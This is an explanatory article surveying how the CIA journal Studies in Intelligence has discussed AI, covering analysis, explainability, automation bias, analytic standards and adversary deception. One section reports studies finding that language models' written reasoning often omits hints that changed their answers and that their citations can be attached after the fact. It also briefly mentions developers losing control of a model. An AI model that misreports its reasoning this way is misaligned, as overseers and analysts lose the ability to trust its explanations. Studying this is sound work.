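# Artificial intelligence in the CIA journal Studies in Intelligence

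## The journal and its first question: can a machine do intelligence analysis?

*Studies in Intelligence* is the professional journal of the US intelligence community (IC), the government agencies that collect and analyse intelligence. It dates from 1955, and the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence publishes it quarterly. Serving and retired officers and outside scholars write for it, mostly about the profession's history and methods. Since 2019, and more often since late 2023, they have also written about artificial intelligence (AI).

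The journal is mainly for officials. A complete issue may stay classified, with only unclassified extracts made public. Every article carries a notice that the views are the author's own and that the US government endorses neither the article's facts nor its interpretations. An editorial board of current and former intelligence community members accepts articles it thinks add to the literature of intelligence, but it need not agree with them. An article is therefore poor evidence of what the CIA thinks about AI. A gap in the public extracts is also poor evidence of this, because the missing argument may be in the classified part.

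DiMolfetta's *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026) reports the agency's official position, as stated by its director, John Ratcliffe, in the summer of 2026. He said that the CIA had to move fast and could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology, because none exists. The journal has published authors who would move more slowly, and at least one who fears that the whole intelligence community is already too slow.

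*Studies in Intelligence 67, No. 4 (Extracts, December 2023)* included three articles on AI, a year after ChatGPT came out, though two were reprints of pieces from 2020. *Studies in Intelligence Vol. 69, No. 4* (2025) had two more. The only article in the public extracts of *Studies in Intelligence Vol. 70, No. 1* (2026) was about espionage in an age of AI. The oldest question in this literature is whether a machine can do an analyst's job, and most of the other questions depend on the answer.

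### What an analyst does and what a language model does

An analyst answers questions for policymakers, such as whether a coalition government abroad will last or how far a weapons programme has progressed. All-source analysis means judging such a question from every kind of reporting, secret and open. The analyst reads the reporting, works out which sources to trust, compares rival explanations and writes a judgment with a stated level of confidence. Colleagues and reviewers then critique it before it reaches a policymaker. Gartin (2019), in *The Future of Analysis*, summarised this work as "read stuff, write stuff". Joseph Gartin had been dean of the CIA's school for analysts and had led the staff of the President's Daily Brief, and he did not mean it dismissively. He describes much of the work as fitting new events into a framework the analyst already has.

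A large language model (LLM) also reads and writes, but in a very different way. It starts as an enormous set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program has the model predict the next word in a passage, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers to improve the next prediction slightly. After training on a vast amount of text, the model can reply to a prompt piece by piece, with each piece based on everything before it. Gleeson (2023), in *Intelligence and Technology*, calls the result mimicry of human intelligence. Newer systems also search documents, run code, and write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer.

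Nobody writes a rule for the model's answers about coalition governments. This matters to the dispute because the early arguments against thinking machines were about machines that followed written rules.

### From extending the analyst to replacing her

In the winter of 1960, Joseph Becker explained in *The Computer* what the new electronic machines might do for intelligence officers. He wrote that computers, properly applied, extend human skills, but that they were no Aladdin's lamps. He also held that a computer does not "think", because it follows operations that a programmer set out in advance after trying to foresee every eventuality.

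Becker was less sceptical than those lines suggest. The National Security Agency was already experimenting with programs that compared incoming reports with an analyst's list of words and flagged the matches. Other programs counted the significant words in a text and printed the four or five sentences that contained most of them as a crude abstract. Becker thought that machine correlations might eventually suggest hypotheses that nobody would have drawn from the raw data, and that "elementary types of problem-solving" lay further ahead. He was also reassuring about jobs, noting that businesses that had bought computers had neither cut their staff nor replaced individuals, and had mostly retrained their existing employees.

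In 2019, Gartin no longer offered that reassurance. He imagines a Monday morning in 2030, when an analyst's digital assistant brings up her judgment from six months earlier that the government of "Farlandia" might break up and that a recession would hasten new elections. The recession has now arrived. A prediction market puts the chance that the prime minister dissolves parliament at 63 percent, up from 44 a week earlier, and the historical rate of no-confidence votes in similar situations is 67 percent. A source she relied on heavily for her last assessment has turned out to be a fabricator. Her own accuracy rating has slipped to 47 percent, slightly worse than a coin toss, so she loses a bonus. The IC in this future still depends on analysts but employs far fewer of them. Software sifts the data, spots discontinuities and synthesises the results, while the analysts provide "theory and structure".

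Gartin bases his case partly on what machines had recently learned to do, such as playing complex board games and recognising faces, and partly on the record of human analysts, which is the more uncomfortable part for his readers. Sherman Kent, the founding figure of CIA analysis, oversaw the 1962 estimate that the Soviet Union would not put strategic weapons in Cuba. Gartin points out that every decade since the Second World War has had a failure of that kind. If very clever people who read a great many reports get such questions wrong, a machine doesn't have to be as good as the profession likes to think in order to replace them.

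John Galascione, a retired CIA officer who had spent his career on foreign nuclear weapons, thought Gartin's 2030 looked like the present with better tools. In *An Inevitable Future?*, which he wrote for internal readers in 2020, Galascione (2023) looks further ahead, to what the subtitle calls the end of human intelligence analysis. (The reprint gives the volume of Gartin's article as 62; it is volume 63, no. 2.) He declines to debate when this will happen, assumes that it is coming, and asks what people should do about it now. A thought experiment like that can show what preparation would involve, but it assumes its forecast and gives no reason to believe it.

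Alice Borene, who had worked across the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, also wrote in 2020 and appeared again in the December 2023 issue. In *This Piece Was Written by a Machine*, Borene (2023) had little doubt that machines would join the work, but saw how, when and in what capacities as open questions. She proposed handing over the routine work of regularly updating an issue and summarising fragmentary reports, which takes up much of an analyst's time.

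People have since built tools for roughly this purpose. *SmartBook* (2023) describes a system that drafts situation reports, which its makers designed with the help of ten intelligence analysts. The analysts wanted it to save time, be transparent and be adjustable to their needs. They held it to no higher standard than a human colleague, and they disagreed about whether training it was part of their job. Design sessions with ten people can show that analysts would accept such help, but not whether the drafts are good enough to rely on. They also can't show whether summary can be separated from judgment as neatly as Borene's proposal needs, since someone who summarises thirty reports has to decide which twenty-five barely matter.

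### The case that judgment stays human

Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, answered Galascione and Borene in the journal in March 2024. He lists Galascione among those who claim that generative AI will end human analysis, which is a little unfair because Galascione's piece was a thought experiment. He largely agrees with Borene that machines can take on the routine work if people check it. He also expects them to beat today's best open-source analysts at tasks such as working out where a photograph was taken, but he denies that they will go on to do the rest of the job.

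Brown's argument starts from the questions analysts get. Some have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a given object is at a given place, but policymakers more often want to know what a foreign leader intends, and the evidence on that is partial, ambiguous and often contradictory. This is true, but it doesn't by itself favour humans, because a human analyst has to work from the same evidence. The argument holds only if people handle such evidence better than machines do.

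Brown thinks they do, because of tacit knowledge, meaning what an expert knows but has not written down and may be unable to put into words. Analysts who have immersed themselves in a country's language and history develop hunches that fill gaps no further collection will fill. This would have been a strong objection to the computers of 1960, since a programmer cannot encode a rule that no expert can state. It is weaker against an LLM, which learns idiom and tone from examples without anyone stating the rules, much as a person does. But an LLM cannot learn this way what was never written down or recorded, such as how a source behaved at a meeting or which liaison service the office has quietly learned to distrust. Brown does not measure how much of an analyst's advantage comes from this kind of knowledge, though it could be measured.

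Brown's boldest premise is that no amount of data will let anyone forecast novel events in a world with such tangled causes. Orrin Clotworthy had been more hopeful in the journal in 1962. In *Some Far-Out Thoughts on Computers*, he wondered whether the coffee crop, bullfight attendance or refrigerator sales might have some bearing on who would become the next president of Guatemala, because every vote has a cause. Few would disagree with Brown if he means only that such forecasts can never be certain, and that limit applies to human analysts too. But he may mean that machines cannot usefully improve estimates of how likely such events are, which is a claim that can be tested.

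ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI models and people the same questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in the models' training text. The questions cover armed conflict, politics, economics and other subjects. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, adjusted for difficulty. Lower is better, and answering "50 percent" every time would earn 0.25 before the adjustment. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people chosen for a long record of accurate forecasts, and 0.101 for the best LLM. The models had been improving steadily, and the institute projected from the trend that they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a wide margin of error.

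The human lead in 2025 was thus real but modest, and it belonged to elite forecasters, not the average analyst on a country desk. That seems a weak foundation for a permanent division of labour. Brown could reply that forecasting tests use questions somebody has already thought to ask, with a closing date and a clear outcome. Brown worries about irregular events that nobody had in view, and high scores on set questions are weak evidence of an ability to anticipate them. How much this matters depends on how often intelligence fails because nobody asked the right question, which was not the problem in 1962, when Kent's office asked the right question about Cuba and got the answer wrong.

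### Becker's article with one word changed

In June 2026 Kenneth Malphurs, a member of the CIA's Senior Analytic Service, revisited Becker's 1960 article to see how much of the current argument was new. In *We Have Been Here Before*, Malphurs (2026) gave a leading AI model the article and asked it to comment on the similarities between Becker's discussion and today's. He then had it rewrite the article with "AI" in place of "computer", changing as little else as possible, and compare the two versions.

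Nearly all of what Becker wrote about people still made sense in the rewrite, including his warning about Aladdin's lamps and his pages on staff who fear the machine, on retraining and on the rearrangement of work. His account of matching reports to analysts' interests also held up, and now reads like a description of an ordinary recommendation system. The hardware passages became absurd. Becker had written that smooth machine translation might be many years off, and with "AI" in the sentence, his caution became a forecast that had underestimated the pace of progress. The most telling change was in the meaning of the statement that the machine does not think. It described how a computer worked in 1960, but Malphurs observes that in the rewrite it becomes a position in a current debate.

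It is an engaging exercise, and a loose one. Malphurs used a single article and had no comparison case. Had he replaced "computer" with "photocopier" or "internet", the paragraphs on nervous staff and overdue training might have survived just as well, and in that case their survival reveals something about offices and very little about AI. Malphurs half concedes this. He says that the analogy should not be forced, and he names four ways in which the present differs:

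- Analysts can use AI in ordinary language, without a programmer or a machine room, so it often arrives before the institution has decided whether to have it.
- It spreads fast, although security rules, computing costs and badly organised data keep its absorption into real work slow.
- It reaches tasks, such as summarising, drafting and translating, that people once thought safe from machines.
- Adversaries and fraudsters have it too.

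His practical conclusions are more about the institution than the model. Officers need training in how models fail and when not to use them, because "Access is not competence." A good model will disappoint if the files it works from are disordered, and so will a successful pilot that then conflicts with security and records rules. Managers should expect jobs to change, with some people moving from writing first drafts to reviewing and correcting them.

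Malphurs also used AI to draft the article, and his account of doing so is perhaps its most useful part. He found the model quick and good at comparing texts, suggesting wording and producing a usable first draft. Without his intervention, it made everything sound slightly more complete than it was, generalised where the subject needed specifics, and tended to sound authoritative instead of expressing doubt. It was weakest at deciding what matters and what to leave out. This is one writer's experience with one essay, but it bears directly on Borene's plan because summarising consists mostly of leaving things out.

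*Software-Defined Intelligence*, by former CIA senior analyst William Schlickenmaier, is more urgent. It proposes a new way of thinking about all intelligence work, not just analysis. It divides the idea into six forms and recommends investments and policy changes to bring it about. Schlickenmaier warns that without change, the IC may become obsolete before it notices. His call for radical change contrasts with Malphurs's request for sober attention to training and workflow, which suggests that there is little settled opinion on the subject.

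### Whether a machine can produce new knowledge

Becker's claim that machines cannot think is still made, but his reason for it does not apply to LLMs. An LLM does not follow steps that a programmer foresaw, so if it cannot think, there must be another reason. Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University offers one in the same June 2026 issue. Her article, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff 2026), is mainly about how generative AI changes the reasoning of the analysts who use it, but it also states flatly that "AI cannot think". Pfaff says that AI cannot model intuitive and emotional patterns of reasoning as humans experience them. She adds that an LLM, if asked whether it can reason, will explain that it can generate patterns but not new knowledge.

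That last piece of evidence is very weak. A model's statements about itself are a product of its training, like the rest of its output, and another model, or the same one with a different prompt, may produce the opposite. Pfaff warns that fluent and confident output can create an illusion of understanding, and the warning must apply to modest output too. She also credits generative AI with forming hypotheses, abstracting and synthesising patterns, so her denial that it thinks seems to depend in good part on reserving the word "think" for people. In the same issue, Malphurs writes that his exercise with the model produced the "core insights" of his article, although he had designed the exercise.

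Mathematics gives a cleaner test because a new result is either right or wrong. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, December 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which an LLM writes short programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores them, and the best ones go back to the LLM as material for its next attempt. The researchers tried it on the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can pick from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. The general claim that AI cannot generate new knowledge is therefore false, whatever one calls the process. Becker was closer to the truth in 1960, when he expected machines to produce new hypotheses.

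A construction of this kind does not show that a model can judge what a foreign leader will do. The mathematical problem was fully stated, nobody had tampered with the premises, and an automatic checker could test every candidate answer. An analyst who warns of an invasion has incomplete evidence, some of it perhaps planted, and no such checker. Even the outcome may not show whether the analyst was right, because if policymakers act on the warning and no invasion follows, it can be very hard to find out whether the warning prevented one or none was coming.

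## Explainability and automation bias

Analysts already have to decide whether to believe a particular answer from an AI system. This decision involves two problems that are easy to confuse. The explainability gap is the user's inability to see what information a system used and why it gave its answer. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

Suppose a program scans satellite photographs and reports that a missile launcher has arrived at a port. If it gives only the word "launcher" and a score, the analyst cannot tell how it reached that result. This is an explainability gap, but there is no automation bias if she still opens the photograph, measures the vehicle and looks for other reporting. Now suppose she knows that the program simply flags any vehicle longer than twelve metres. She is in a hurry and passes the report on without looking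 at the photograph, and the vehicle turns out to be a timber lorry. This is automation bias without an explainability gap, because she knew the basis of the answer but didn't check whether the answer was right.

An explanation can make automation bias worse. For example, the program might add a fluent paragraph about the shape of the tarpaulin and a visible lifting arm when its answer was really based on a file name containing the words "missile brigade". The analyst might read the paragraph, feel that she has examined the reasoning, and never open the photograph. She might have been more suspicious of a score with no explanation.

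### Gleeson's case that experts will refuse

Dennis Gleeson, a former director of strategy for analytic systems at the CIA, was concerned mainly with the explainability gap. He argued in the journal in December 2023 that analysts will hold a machine to the same standard as a colleague. Their training covers past intelligence failures and their causes, such as poor sourcing and faulty logic. They therefore expect a colleague to show where a claim comes from and how confident he is in it, and they care about this as much as about the answer. But analysts cannot see which facts an LLM draws on or how it connects them, so its answer "might as well have come from a fortune cookie". Gleeson concluded that analysts will not take AI seriously until it is transparent enough for them to explain its answers to others.

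He also predicts that the rejection will begin with analysts asking questions to which they already know the answers. If the reply is thinner than the Wikipedia page, they will go back to keyword searches. This is a sensible way to test a tool, but it can mislead. A model may do badly on an analyst's speciality and still be useful on a neighbouring subject she knows less well, or it may do well on subjects she knows well and fail where she most needs help.

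Gleeson's remedies focus more on the organisation's data than on the model. He argues that models go out of date within a year while the organisation's knowledge lasts, so the organisation should clean and enrich its data first. It should also capture some of its analysts' tacit knowledge, which leaves traces in what they open, tag, file and cite. A system could use those traces to weight documents. It could also use analysts' past papers and talks to track how their thinking on a subject had changed.

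These traces record analysts' habits along with their expertise. If an office spent ten years ignoring reports that contradicted its view, a system that weights documents by use will ignore them too, and more consistently. The traces also show that an analyst set a report aside, but not why.

Gleeson proposes an A/B test to find out whether cleaning data is worth the effort. The same model answers questions from two versions of the organisation's data, one as it stands and one cleaned and enriched, and testers compare accuracy and the number of fabrications. Using the same model is good design because any difference should then come from the data. The test would also need agreed answers, graders who do not know which version produced each reply, and data cleaners who have not seen the questions. But it would measure accuracy, not explainability, and cleaner data could make a model right more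 often without helping its users see why.

### What citations and written reasoning have changed

Gleeson's complaint that users cannot check the information behind an answer is now at least partly out of date. He was describing chatbots that mostly answered from their training. Many systems now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they first search a collection of documents, then add the passages they find to the prompt and cite them in the reply. An analyst can open the cited report and see whether it supports the sentence.

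The journal's discussion of explainability has dated less than its footnotes suggest. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes a correct citation, where the source supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model actually used the source to produce the claim. A model can recall an answer from training and then attach a document that happens to agree. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats a test of this by Wallat and colleagues and adds a control. It also points out that three recent search agents were rewarded in training for correct final answers, and that the papers introducing them report answer quality but not how many citations are faithful.

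A correct citation is often good enough for an analyst who only wants support for a fact. But three citations don't show that three reports led to the model's judgment, as she might assume. The judgment may have come from old press coverage in the training data, and might have been the same if the reports had contradicted it.

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that models reliably chose relevant documents but were much worse at identifying the exact passage that supported a claim. If a model cites a sixty-page document without the right passage, the analyst has to find the passage herself, and she may not do so when she is busy.

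Newer models write out reasoning that looks like what Gleeson wanted, but their answers may not depend on most of it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models by deleting one sentence of the written reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. In most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 percent of the steps were necessary. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro on school mathematics was 54 percent, so the result depends on the model and the task. The test is rough, since a step may seem unnecessary only because another sentence repeats it, and some tasks, such as telling whether a film review is favourable, need little reasoning.

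*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers added hints to prompts. The hints clearly changed the models' answers, but the models, including newer reasoning models, often did not mention them in their stated reasoning. This is worrying for analysts because their prompts are full of hints, starting with how they word the question.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a review from November, found that no leading developer reports comprehensive tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some evaluations, but their methods differ. Google DeepMind does not report such evaluations systematically in its safety framework reports, though it has published separate research on the question. So an analyst can now see many of the facts behind an answer but still cannot be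 sure how the model connected them.

Human analysts aren't transparent in this sense either. Gleeson himself says that they weigh information intuitively. The intelligence community requires them to write an argument that others can check, not a faithful record of their thinking, and it can hold AI-drafted judgments to the same requirement.

### An AI-drafted judgment under Directive 203

The requirement is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the IC. Gerald McMahon, a government intelligence analyst, traces the standards to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, after which Congress ordered ODNI to make someone responsible for analytic quality. His *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) works out what an AI tool would have to do to satisfy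 two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards, those on assumptions and alternatives. The invented example below also covers the standards on sourcing and uncertainty.

Suppose a tool drafts this about the imaginary country of Norland:

> We assess with high confidence that Norland will probably restart its closed Varda reactor by June. Covert deliveries to the site have resumed, and multiple sources confirm that engineers have returned.

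It cites three documents. A report on satellite images notes lorries arriving after midnight on four dates. An embassy cable relays a local contact's claim that the engineers are back. A newspaper article makes the same claim.

The directive requires the product to describe the quality and credibility of its sources, including their access, motives and the possibility of deception. The analyst reads the article and finds that the reporter spoke to the embassy's contact, who had heard about the engineers from a cousin, so the "multiple sources" are one man with second-hand knowledge. Each citation is correct, so a program that compared every sentence with its source would have found nothing wrong.

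In the directive's scale, "probably" means a likelihood of 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certainly" 95 to 99. "High confidence" describes the basis for the judgment rather than the likelihood of the event. The directive forbids putting the two in the same sentence, as this draft does, but software could easily correct that. It is harder to know why the model chose "probably", which it may have used because sentences like this usually contain it. Malphurs's complaint that AI drafts sound surer than they should applies to "high confidence" too. The analyst has to make her own estimate and explain its basis.

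**Assumptions.** According to the image report, lorries came at night. The draft presents "covert" as a fact, but it is an interpretation. In a similar example from McMahon, a surveillance team sees a suspect run red lights and drive the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool should report these details separately from the claim that he was trying to evade surveillance, and cite a source for why such driving suggests it. The Norland draft also relies on the unstated assumption that the engineers have come to run the reactor. The directive calls for stating assumptions when an argument depends on them, and for explaining what follows if they are wrong.

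The draft offers no alternative explanations, though engineers and lorries would also turn up if Norland were dismantling the reactor. The directive calls for plausible alternatives and for signs that would make them more or less likely. McMahon adds that the tool should explain why an alternative was less persuasive.

After checking, the analyst might write:

> Norland is roughly as likely as not to restart the Varda reactor by June. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one contact with second-hand knowledge and on images of lorries whose cargo we cannot identify. We assume that the engineers have come to operate the plant. Deliveries of fresh fuel would support this, while removal of waste would suggest they are dismantling it.

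This is less impressive than the draft but much more useful. However, an LLM could have produced text in this form if asked, and a tidy paragraph on alternatives doesn't show that anyone considered them. The directive also requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning, and that awareness is hard to check from the text.

The current text of Directive 203 does not mention AI. A December 2022 amendment dealt with the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias and politicisation, and another requires annual training in the standards. The archived list in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still includes Directive 203, with a notice that IC policies are under review. ODNI's separate directive on AI, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, leaves analytic bias to Directive 203 and its implementing guidance.

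McMahon proposed to fill the gap with a paragraph requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own independent judgment and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He also wants the IC's tools to meet the explainability principles of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of which requires explanations to correctly reflect how the system reached its output. Given the evidence about written reasoning, it would be difficult to certify that any current LLM meets this principle. The rule about independent judgment is also hard to enforce. McMahon himself expects that it may become difficult to separate what the tool suggested from what the analyst thinks.

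### Experiments on people who trust machines

Brown bases his article's warning about human reasoning on two studies. He reports that people in one study who had a high-quality AI became lazy and careless over time, and that people in the other absorbed an AI's biases and kept them after they stopped using it.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* begins with a simple model. A recruiter can make the effort to judge a candidate herself, which guarantees a correct answer, or she can simply follow a machine's signal. She makes the effort only when the signal leaves her in real doubt. A more precise machine leaves her in doubt less often, so she checks less, and some of its errors get through. In the model, she is least accurate with a machine of intermediate precision, because she always checks a useless machine and never needs to check a perfect one.

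Fabrizio Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applicants on mathematical ability alone. Each recruiter judged 44 applications, of which the last 32 counted. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew the candidates' real scores. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was near-perfect, about 85 percent accurate, or about 75 percent accurate, and told those with an AI how accurate it was.

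Recruiters without AI were right 72.3 percent of the time. The 85 percent tool raised this by 2.1 percentage points and the 75 percent tool by 3.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker tool did better by about 0.2 points on a ten-point measure that accounted for their confidence, but the statistical evidence for that gap was borderline. The clearest result was that recruiters with the weaker tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those working alone, who averaged 20 seconds. Recruiters with the better tool took about as long as those working alone.

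This supports a narrower claim than Brown's. The weaker tool made people work harder, but there is little sign that the better one made them work less than they would have without it. The better tool's effect on accuracy also didn't change much between the first and second halves of the task, so the data don't support "over time". On average, recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, but Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular account, Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as saying they made worse ones.

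Recruiters also lost accuracy, on balance, by overruling the tool, a problem that the phrase "asleep at the wheel" obscures. Those given the tool that was 85 percent accurate were right about 74 percent of the time, some ten points less than if they had copied it every time. Recruiters who described themselves as experienced gained less from the near-perfect tool than the others did, because they were more willing to trust their own judgment. This gives some support to Gleeson's expectation that experts will resist, but it also suggests that their resistance may be a mistake.

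Brown's source for the lasting bias is an October 2023 *Scientific American* article. Its headline matches the finding of *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), published that month. Volunteers diagnosed an invented disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in simulated tissue samples. Some had advice from a supposed AI that was right on 50 of 60 samples and wrong on all ten where the split was 40 to 60. People working without the advice found those ten fairly easy.

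In the second of three experiments, with 199 online volunteers, people who had the AI's help misjudged 35 percent of those samples, against 6 percent for people without it. After the AI's help ended, the first group still misjudged 18 percent, against 5 percent for the second. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37 percent to 33 percent after the help ended. Four in five participants in that experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so noticing that a tool errs does not reliably protect people from its errors.

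The volunteers are only loosely comparable to analysts. They had learned an invented task a few minutes earlier and had no background knowledge to check the machine's advice against. The second phase followed directly after the first, so the experiments show that the bias outlasted the advice, but not that it lasts for weeks. A 2026 follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used the same kind of task and found that a warning reduced the bias people picked up.

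Neither of Brown's studies used an LLM. McMahon cites later research by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on knowledge workers using generative AI, and reports that the tools improved some people's performance but lowered the quality of work on tasks the tools were bad at. These workers' situation seems closer to an analyst's, because users often find it hard to tell which tasks those are.

### Pfaff and the framing of the question

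Pfaff's research note of June 2026 concerns an earlier stage than the decision to accept or reject an answer. She argues that generative AI affects how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider before they reach a conclusion. She draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking takes place across people, tools and surroundings as well as inside one person's head. A human colleague can influence a discussion in the same way, but an AI system can influence an analyst's reasoning repeatedly, and do so with every analyst in the building.

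If she is right, ordinary checking will miss some of the damage. Suppose the Norland analyst had asked the tool why the reactor was about to restart, and it had listed three possible motives. The analyst might check each one carefully, find every citation correct, and still never consider the possibility of dismantling.

Besides the illusion of understanding, Pfaff expects several effects. Analysts may pass convincing but wrong hypotheses on to colleagues. Junior analysts may get less of the back-and-forth with mentors through which they learn judgment. Views may drift towards the most common interpretation, although the profession's standards value dissent. Under pressure, the analyst may become an arbiter of the machine's reasoning where she used to do the reasoning herself. The note reports no new data on any of this. Her five recommendations are more open to testing than the diagnosis:

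1. **Label AI contributions and describe the prompts.** Researchers could plant errors in draft papers, label the AI passages in half of them, and count how many errors reviewers catch in each half.
2. **Protect dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques for weighing alternatives.** Analysts could work through the same case with and without a required devil's advocate, using a tool that leans towards a wrong answer.
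3. **Use several AI models together with human judgment.** A trial could compare the range of hypotheses that analysts produce with one model and with several, and see whether the right one is among them.
4. **Train analysts in the limitations of AI.** Trained and untrained analysts could review the same flawed output.
5. **Keep audit logs and review failures afterwards.** This is harder to test, because serious failures are rare and an agency cannot easily run with logs in one half and without them in the other.

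On the fourth, the follow-up experiment on warnings suggests that telling people about AI error can help, at least in a task with coloured cells. On the second, working on a problem alone first may do less to help analysts resist a tool than many people would expect. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the volunteers who did so misjudged 7 percent of the critical samples, and then 37 percent once the AI began to advise them.

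McMahon had noticed two years earlier that labelling is difficult in practice because an analyst may not know that an AI tool sorted, translated or summarised material before it reached her, and so cannot declare it. Using several models may also help less than Pfaff hopes if they learned from much the same text and share the same conventional view. Pfaff's concern about junior analysts will take longest to settle, because researchers would have to follow new recruits for years while their tools keep changing.

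## Adversaries with AI: deception, fabricated sources and surveillance

Trusting a tool too readily is more dangerous when an adversary is trying to make it produce wrong answers. Brown argued in 2024 that intelligence differs from data science because an opponent hides, distorts and plants evidence. A researcher who designs her study well can usually find the information she needs. Brown compares an analyst to someone doing a jigsaw puzzle while another person steals pieces and adds others from a different puzzle. This argument depends on an adversary, unlike his argument from uncertainty, which would hold even if nobody lied.

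A system that finds patterns in reporting is a good target for such an adversary. If it treats a claim as more likely when several reports agree, an opponent who knows this can give the same false story to an embassy contact and a journalist, then repeat it on a telephone line he knows is tapped. Each report is genuine and can be cited correctly, and each makes the system rate the story as more likely. In the Norland example, one man became "multiple sources" by accident, but an opponent could do this on purpose. If he has a similar model, he can also test the deception on it privately until it works.

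People fall for planted evidence too, but analysts in different offices have different doubts, so a story that fools one may not fool another. If they all rely on one model, a single deception can reach all of them. Adversaries can also use AI to produce false material, which is partly why Malphurs thinks adopting AI now has a defensive purpose.

### Advice for case officers

While Brown wrote about analysts, *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) is about human intelligence (HUMINT), the secret information that people provide, usually to a case officer who recruits and meets them. Thomas Mulligan is a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, partly as a case officer in Latin America. He says his article is about what people in HUMINT ought to do and makes few claims about current operations.

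Mulligan says that unless headquarters has requested specialised information, an officer may hear something valuable and not recognise it. He thinks this problem is acute for AI because the jargon is unfamiliar and useful subjects range very widely, from chip supply chains and export-control evasion to incidents in which developers lose control of a model. He would rather give every officer basic training than rely on a few experts. He also says officers should expect unusual motives. Some people who work on AI might help the United States to beat China, while others care much more about the danger of AI itself and would want to hear that only the United States can develop it carefully. That argument seems fragile, since these people are well placed to judge whether it is true.

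Mulligan also worries about sources who invent their information. Keeping up a false persona for years used to take intelligence and a talent for storytelling, and convincing fake photographs or documents usually required the help of an intelligence service. Now an LLM can write the story and other generative tools can make the pictures. He expects this to tempt existing sources who have lost their access, as well as strangers whose job titles only suggest that they have access. He says sources "may already" be doing this but gives no example.

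An LLM can make a false report plausible, but it cannot give the fabricator access to secrets. Checking whether a story is coherent should therefore become much less useful, while checking it against facts the source could not have guessed should remain as useful as before. Often, though, nobody can check the most valuable reports against such facts.

### A lie detector that is right 98 percent of the time

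AI might also help catch fabricators. Mulligan cites a 2025 model by Yuan and colleagues that used facial movements, gaze and head position to tell liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory. He expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98 percent accuracy, if few of the people tested were lying, many of those the model flagged would be telling the truth.

Suppose a service has 1,000 sources, of whom 20 are fabricators, and the model is right about 98 percent of each group:

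| | Fabricators | Honest sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 20 | about 20 | about 39 |
| Cleared | fewer than 1 | about 960 | about 961 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

With 98 percent accuracy, the model flags nearly all of the 20 fabricators but also about 20 of the 980 honest sources, so half of its alarms are false. If accuracy in the field fell to 90 percent, the model would flag 18 fabricators and 98 honest sources, and about five in six alarms would be false. An officer who dropped everyone flagged would then lose far more good sources than bad ones.

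The model could still help decide whom to check more closely, since even at 90 percent accuracy it would narrow 1,000 people to 116. But it looks for signs of lying, so a sincere source with bad information would pass, as the Norland contact who believed his cousin probably would.

The numbers are quite different for walk-ins, people who approach an embassy uninvited and offer secrets. Mulligan writes that most are disturbed, fabricating, sent by a hostile service or otherwise unhelpful, though some of the best sources in history began this way. He suggests that an AI system should handle the first contact, so that officers don't have to meet dangerous people. If 80 of 100 walk-ins are bad and the system is 90 percent accurate, it flags 72 bad ones and two good ones. Nearly every flag is correct, but a service that turns away everyone flagged loses a tenth of its genuine volunteers, and one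 of those might have been worth more than all the trouble saved. This supports his more modest suggestion that the system could help officers weigh the risk of a meeting.

### Watching everyone and watching known officers

Hostile services can use similar tools against case officers. Following a trained officer used to take several teams, vehicles and a lot of waiting, so only the most capable services could do it regularly. Mulligan expects cameras, small drones and software that recognises faces and behaviour to make surveillance much cheaper. The biggest change is in searching the recordings, nearly all of which show innocent people.

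Mulligan sees a limit to this, based on the same arithmetic as the lie detector. Every day many people in a city drop paper cups, and occasionally one of them is an officer leaving something for an agent to collect. Suppose 100,000 people drop litter in a day and two of them are officers. A system with 98 percent accuracy would flag both officers along with about 2,000 litterers, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be right. He doubts that any system could tell officers from litterers even this well.

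If the service watches only the officers it knows about, and they drop 20 things in a week, two of them for agents, it can examine all 20 without a sophisticated detector. Mulligan therefore thinks an officer's cover, the false identity or job that hides his real work, will matter more. He expects officers who do not pose as diplomats or other officials to play a larger role. He also warns that a betrayal like that of Harold Nicholson, an instructor who sold the names of CIA trainees to Moscow, could now be catastrophic.

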